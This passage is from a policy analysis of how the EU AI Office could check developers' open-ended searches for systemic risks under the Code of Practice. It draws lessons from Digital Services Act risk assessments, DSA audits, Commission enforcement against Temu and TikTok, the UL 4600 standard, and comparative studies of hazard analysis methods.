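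A fairer test would be a serious harm that is not one of the four named risks, comes from a model that Article 55 clearly covers, and emerges now that the Commission can enforce the rules. Widespread emotional dependence on a new chatbot would be an example.

### Relying on developers' own accounts

Some critics think the AI Office depends too much on what developers choose to tell it. In November 2026, the advocacy groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made this case in an open letter to the European Council, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, they argued that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on developers' "self-declarations", and that the EU should be able to verify claims about things like computing power and evaluation results. They also wanted the Commission to be ready to move from information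 requests to evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

Accounts differ on how the EU found out about the Hugging Face intrusion. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. Euractiv, however, links to a report that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act. Both could be true if the notification came after the post, and in either case the information came from OpenAI.

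The AI Office can check a claim about an evaluation result by running the test again. A claim to have searched thoroughly is harder to check, because the AI Office would need to know what a thorough search would have found. Unlike outsiders, though, it receives every signatory's Model Reports. If one company treats emotional dependence as a systemic risk and another company with a similar model does not mention it, the AI Office can ask the second company why. Comparing reports would not reveal a risk that every company had overlooked.

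Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that the Code specifies the stages at which developers should disclose information but largely lets them decide what is relevant, so value judgements can be mistaken for technical details.

Martino Lena's clearest example is OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal in a test of its dangerous capabilities did not show whether it could have done the task. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, which risks overstating what the model can do but avoids missing a real danger. Martino Lena considers this defensible, but she objects that OpenAI does not identify it in the system card as a choice about which error to prefer.

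She proposes that the AI Office maintain a public taxonomy of the points at which developers make such judgements, from risk identification to monitoring after release. Developers would have to state what they decided at each point and on what principles. The AI Office could then compare companies and challenge those that stood out.

This would suit Measure 2.1 well, because deciding that a risk is not specific to the most advanced models is partly a judgement about which error to prefer. A developer would have to say how much evidence it had required before dropping emotional dependence as a risk, instead of reporting only that the risk was not systemic. The proposal would help less with dangers that nobody at the company had considered, since there would be no decision to disclose. Martino Lena also deliberately sets no standard for the decisions themselves, so a developer could openly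 explain a poor search and still comply.

The Commission does not seem to have directly answered the complaint about self-declarations. The closest reply came from Virkkunen in October, when she responded to technology companies' criticism that the rules are already out of date. She told Reuters that legislators had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. Of these, only the outside experts do much to check the developer's own account, and under the Code they test for risks the developer has already identified.

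The AI Office may be moving towards closer checks. It has published a workshop report on the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators, and the European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to advise on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk. Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies. A team with access to internal records could read which risks staff had considered and the reasons they gave for rejecting any of them. The Commission can already request those records under Article 91.

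## How have lists combined with open searches worked in other fields?

The best-documented case is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It requires very large online platforms to assess four listed categories of risk and any other systemic risk. Companies have mostly stayed within the list, and when they have reported something new, a regulator or outside critic had often raised it already. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also combines a list with an open search, and its assessors are supposed to ask whether the result is reasonably complete.

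### Article 34 of the Digital Services Act

Article 34 applies to the largest platforms and search engines, which must diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks that arise from the design, functioning or use of their services. The assessment has to include four categories:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic debate, elections and public security;
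- negative effects relating to gender-based violence, public health, children, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Companies repeat the assessment every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks. They must consider how particular parts of the service affect each risk. *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) lists these parts as algorithms, content moderation, the enforcement of terms and conditions, advertising, and the handling of data. The Code's Measure 2.1 has no comparable list of things that every search must examine.

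The DSA also has no equivalent of the Code's filter for risks specific to the most advanced models. A large platform has to assess hate speech even if small forums spread it too. Hacker and colleagues think the DSA identifies systemic risks better than the AI Act does, although the DSA never defines the term. They also report other scholars' worry that an open-ended list without a definition lets political pressure and bargaining with the platforms determine its meaning.

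The DSA's four categories are far broader than the Code's four specified risks. They are closer to the five types of risk, such as risks to public health, from which a signatory to the Code starts its open-ended search. A platform may therefore have searched well even if it names nothing outside the four categories. A fairer test is whether it found specific dangers within them that nobody had pointed out.

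### What the platforms named

*Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (Watolla, 2026) examined the first two rounds of risk assessments from social media companies and cited 16 reports. Only Meta added a category of its own, "Deceptive and Misleading", which covers content and behaviour designed to deceive or defraud users. Even this arguably belongs under the existing headings, since fraud is illegal. The other companies divided the official categories into smaller ones, such as terrorist content and copyright infringement. Few companies defined systemic risk, and those that did kept close to the DSA's wording. Watolla's examples of what companies identified all come from the 2024 reports, so the study is weaker evidence about the following year.

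Addictive design is a useful test of how well companies search for risks within the DSA's categories, because the recitals mention it and the companies know their own products. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) covered Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Only Google explicitly acknowledged that a service's design might encourage addiction, in its discussion of children on YouTube. The phrase "problematic use" appears once in Facebook's 95-page report, as background to a safeguard. X recognised that heavy use might increase the risk of depression and self-harm, but the safeguard it cited was a ban on encouraging suicide, which does little about heavy use. The group campaigns for stricter enforcement, but readers can check its quotations against the published reports.

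Payments to people who post are a better test of the open search, because Article 34 does not list them among the parts of a service to examine. A platform that shares revenue with popular accounts may reward those that spread alarming falsehoods. What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) concluded that social media platforms had still not adequately assessed such schemes in their third round of reports, although they had launched or retired several in the meantime.

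Outsiders did notice this danger. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), which brings together national regulators, publishes an annual overview of systemic risks. Its second edition, which covers 25 services, records a warning from civil society groups that platforms' payment policies may indirectly finance criminal organisations. The Board says it includes risks that companies did not identify if several independent experts corroborated them. So outsiders do some of the searching for risks beyond the companies' own lists.

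Progress between rounds has been uneven. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* found no substantive change in how companies approached risks to civic debate and elections. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) write that the newest reports contain more additions. Snapchat added two risks: access by children under 13 and the recruitment of children into crime. Both relate directly to the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on protecting minors.

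Google added people's use of AI when thinking about suicide or self-harm, and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Unhealthy relationships are very close to emotional dependence, which is not a category in Google's Frontier Safety Framework. Under the DSA, Google could not have dropped this risk on the grounds that older chatbots cause it too. But the risk was well known by 2026, so Google hardly needed an original search to name it.

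Article 34 now also applies to ChatGPT, which the Commission added to the list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). So OpenAI will have to assess ChatGPT's effects on mental well-being whatever it decides under the Code, although it may argue that the duty covers only the search function.

### What the auditors checked

Every platform under Article 34 must hire an independent auditor each year to assess whether it complies with the DSA. In principle, the auditor could ask which risks the company had missed. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reviewed all 19 audits from the first cycle and found that the auditors mostly checked procedure. They asked whether the company had documented a process and connected each risk to a safeguard.

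Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, reports that when the accounting firm EY audited YouTube, for example, it inspected the criteria YouTube used to score each risk but apparently did not form its own view of which risks the service posed. This is partly due to the EU's rules for these audits, which require auditors to analyse whether a company diligently identified its risks, but give most of their detail on how the company carried out the assessment.

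EY's contract with Meta also said that EY would give no opinions on legal interpretation. EY audited Facebook against the text of the DSA, supplemented by Meta's definitions where available. An auditor who works this way has no independent standard for an adequate search, and so can hardly conclude that a company's search was inadequate.

The auditors gave no opinion on the main risk duties for four services (AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok) because the Commission was already investigating those services. They argued that the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for withholding an opinion for this reason, and points out that outside scrutiny matters most where a regulator already suspects a problem.

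X's auditor, FTI Consulting, gave its opinion despite an investigation and was the only auditor in that cycle to reach negative conclusions on the risk duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. It also criticised X for treating its "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy only as a safeguard. Under that policy, borderline posts stay online but fewer people see them. FTI expected X to consider whether leaving the posts up might also create risk, which is the kind of question a hazard analysis should raise.

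X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on these duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no opinion on the matters under investigation. Albert cannot prove that X switched because FTI was critical, and the DSA allows companies to change auditors, but the switch shows how easily a company can replace a critical auditor.

The audits look much tougher when judged by their overall opinions, which cover all of a company's duties under the DSA. Compact (2026) counted 19 services with negative opinions in the second cycle, one with a positive opinion, and one with a positive opinion with comments. In the first cycle, every report except Wikipedia's contained at least one negative conclusion, but only X received one on identifying, assessing or mitigating systemic risks.

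### What the Commission found

The European Commission has been more willing than most auditors to judge the content of an assessment. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million over its risk assessment. According to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence from its own service, and seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products.

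The Commission had its own evidence from an independent testing organisation, which bought goods on Temu as a mystery shopper. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained excessive levels of chemicals or had parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and market surveillance authorities also supplied data.

In November 2026, the Commission published preliminary findings that TikTok had named a risk but had not analysed it well enough. The risk is that TikTok's feed repeatedly shows someone videos on themes such as sadness or body image, each of them harmless alone. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that TikTok's 2025 report calls this "Concentrated Content" and recognises that it may harm well-being. But TikTok gave one overall rating to a broad category that also included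 extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges.

TikTok then supported its rating of the remaining risk partly with the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules. That number doesn't measure repeated exposure to videos that the rules allow. Someone who read only the report's headings would conclude that TikTok had covered the danger.

Both cases concern risks within the four categories. The Commission could send a mystery shopper to Temu because it already knew that illegal products were a danger. It would have to discover a risk that nobody had listed before it could penalise a platform for overlooking it.

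### UL 4600

UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous vehicles. Developers that follow it write a safety case, and it sets out what the case should address. Each requirement has a list of topics called "prompt elements". Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* describes their four grades: mandatory, required, highly recommended and recommended.

According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, the developer may leave out listed topics that do not apply to its vehicle and expand the safety case to address concerns unique to its design. The standard's second edition includes requirements on getting out of the vehicle safely. The maker of a small delivery robot that carries no passengers could presumably skip that topic, but it might need to add the danger of a child climbing onto the robot.

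UL 4600 relies on the design team to identify hazards that nobody has listed. The standard's scope, as reproduced by ANSI (the American National Standards Institute), describes the prompt lists as "non-exhaustive" and the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient. Teams are expected to add items to the lists. The developer must keep a hazard log, but any reasonable approach to listing hazards can be acceptable. Like Measure 2.1, UL 4600 is therefore weak on requiring a documented method that others could repeat.

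UL 4600 provides a better check on the result than the DSA, because its assessments emphasise whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. Most DSA auditors did not ask this about the risks companies had identified. UL, which publishes the standard, can update it whenever it needs to, so a danger that one company discovers could fairly quickly become a prompt for every other company. In the second edition, published in March 2022, UL revised the requirements for hazard logs and for external and independent assessment.

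The four grades are also useful. The Code has only two, compulsory risks and examples. A grade in between might have required a signatory to address discrimination unless it could explain why the risk did not apply to its model.

Companies rarely publish their full safety cases, so it is hard to say how often developers have found hazards beyond UL 4600's prompts. The standard is better evidence of how to design such a rule than of what the rule achieves. That could change if Congress passes the BUILD America 250 Act. According to ULSE, the UL organisation that develops the standard, the bill would require manufacturers of autonomous trucks to show in a safety case that their trucks are at least as safe as trucks without automated driving.

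### Do systematic methods find more hazards?

Neither UL 4600 nor the Code prescribes a search method. This matters less if all competent methods find much the same hazards, but the few studies that compare methods have produced conflicting results on whether they do.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016) report the result most favourable to STPA in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They had 21 students apply STPA, fault tree analysis and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) to three systems: train doors, anti-lock brakes and aircraft collision avoidance. STPA produced a wider range of software safety requirements than the two older methods, but beginners needed more time to apply it. The students found the three methods about equally easy to use. However, the experiment was small, and it measured the requirements the students wrote down,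 so it could not show how many real hazards all three methods had missed.

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues got a less favourable result when they compared FMEA with STPA on a car's forward collision avoidance system. They concluded that the two methods "deliver similar analysis results", which may seem surprising given Khlaaf's view that FMEA suits software poorly. However, they studied only one system and took the STPA results from an earlier study. If some of the same people worked on both analyses, what they learned from the STPA could have helped them with the FMEA.

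Teikari reviewed four methods for use in nuclear control systems and reported that STPA had found faults in some systems that traditional methods had missed, but also had reservations about STPA. Safety engineers on a mailing list debated a comparison of STPA with ARP 4761, a set of aerospace safety guidelines (*A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, 2014). One engineer pointed out that the comparison had only reworked an example from the guidelines. Another replied that this is a standard way to compare methods but warned against generalising too far from it, and agreed that the industry needed something better than the traditional techniques.

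All these studies compare established methods with each other, and none tests one against what the Code allows, such as a literature review and a few conversations with experts. They therefore give the AI Office little reason to insist on STPA in particular, and they do not show how much a developer loses by using no established method. They also concern systems with a narrow job. Engineers can list every command that a train door controller gives, but not everything that a chatbot might say.

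### What kept the search from shrinking to the list

| | Digital Services Act | UL 4600 | The Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Four broad categories | Prompts in four grades | Four specified risks, plus examples to draw upon |
| Open part | Any other systemic risk | Further items relevant to the design | Any other systemic risk |
| Requirements for the search | No set method, but the company must examine named parts of its service | No set method, but the developer must keep a hazard log | No set method, but the signatory must list, analyse and decide |
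| Who checks it | An auditor that the company hires, and the Commission | Assessors, who ask whether the safety case is reasonably complete | The AI Office |

The strongest criticisms of platforms' assessments concern a specific part of the service that Article 34 requires companies to examine. FTI found that X had not properly assessed its recommender system, and the Commission made the same finding about Temu and, provisionally, about TikTok. A rule can therefore make a search easier to check by naming what companies must examine, without prescribing a full method such as STPA. The Code's list of risk sources in Appendix 1.3 could serve the same purpose. If signatories had to record what they concluded about each source, the AI Office could see which ones they had skipped.

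Evidence from outside the companies also mattered. Snapchat added risks after the Commission published guidelines, and mystery shopping showed that Temu's assessment was weak. Warnings from the AI Office could influence signatories' searches in the same way, if someone outside those companies noticed the dangers first.

Independent auditors helped less than one might expect. Annual audits of each signatory's search for risks would probably achieve little unless the AI Office first explained what an adequate search involves, because auditors without a standard tend to adopt the company's. Making it harder for companies to replace an auditor after a critical report would also help.

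Much of the criticism was possible because the DSA requires platforms to publish their assessments, which let campaigners compare what Facebook and YouTube wrote about addiction. They cannot compare the full Model Reports under the Code in this way.

The comparison with AI models has limits. A platform assesses a service that has been running for years, so it can draw on complaints, user data and outside research. A new model has no such record before its release, which probably makes the open search harder for AI developers. But a developer can test an unreleased model in thousands of simulated conversations, while a platform cannot easily simulate how millions of people will behave towards one another.
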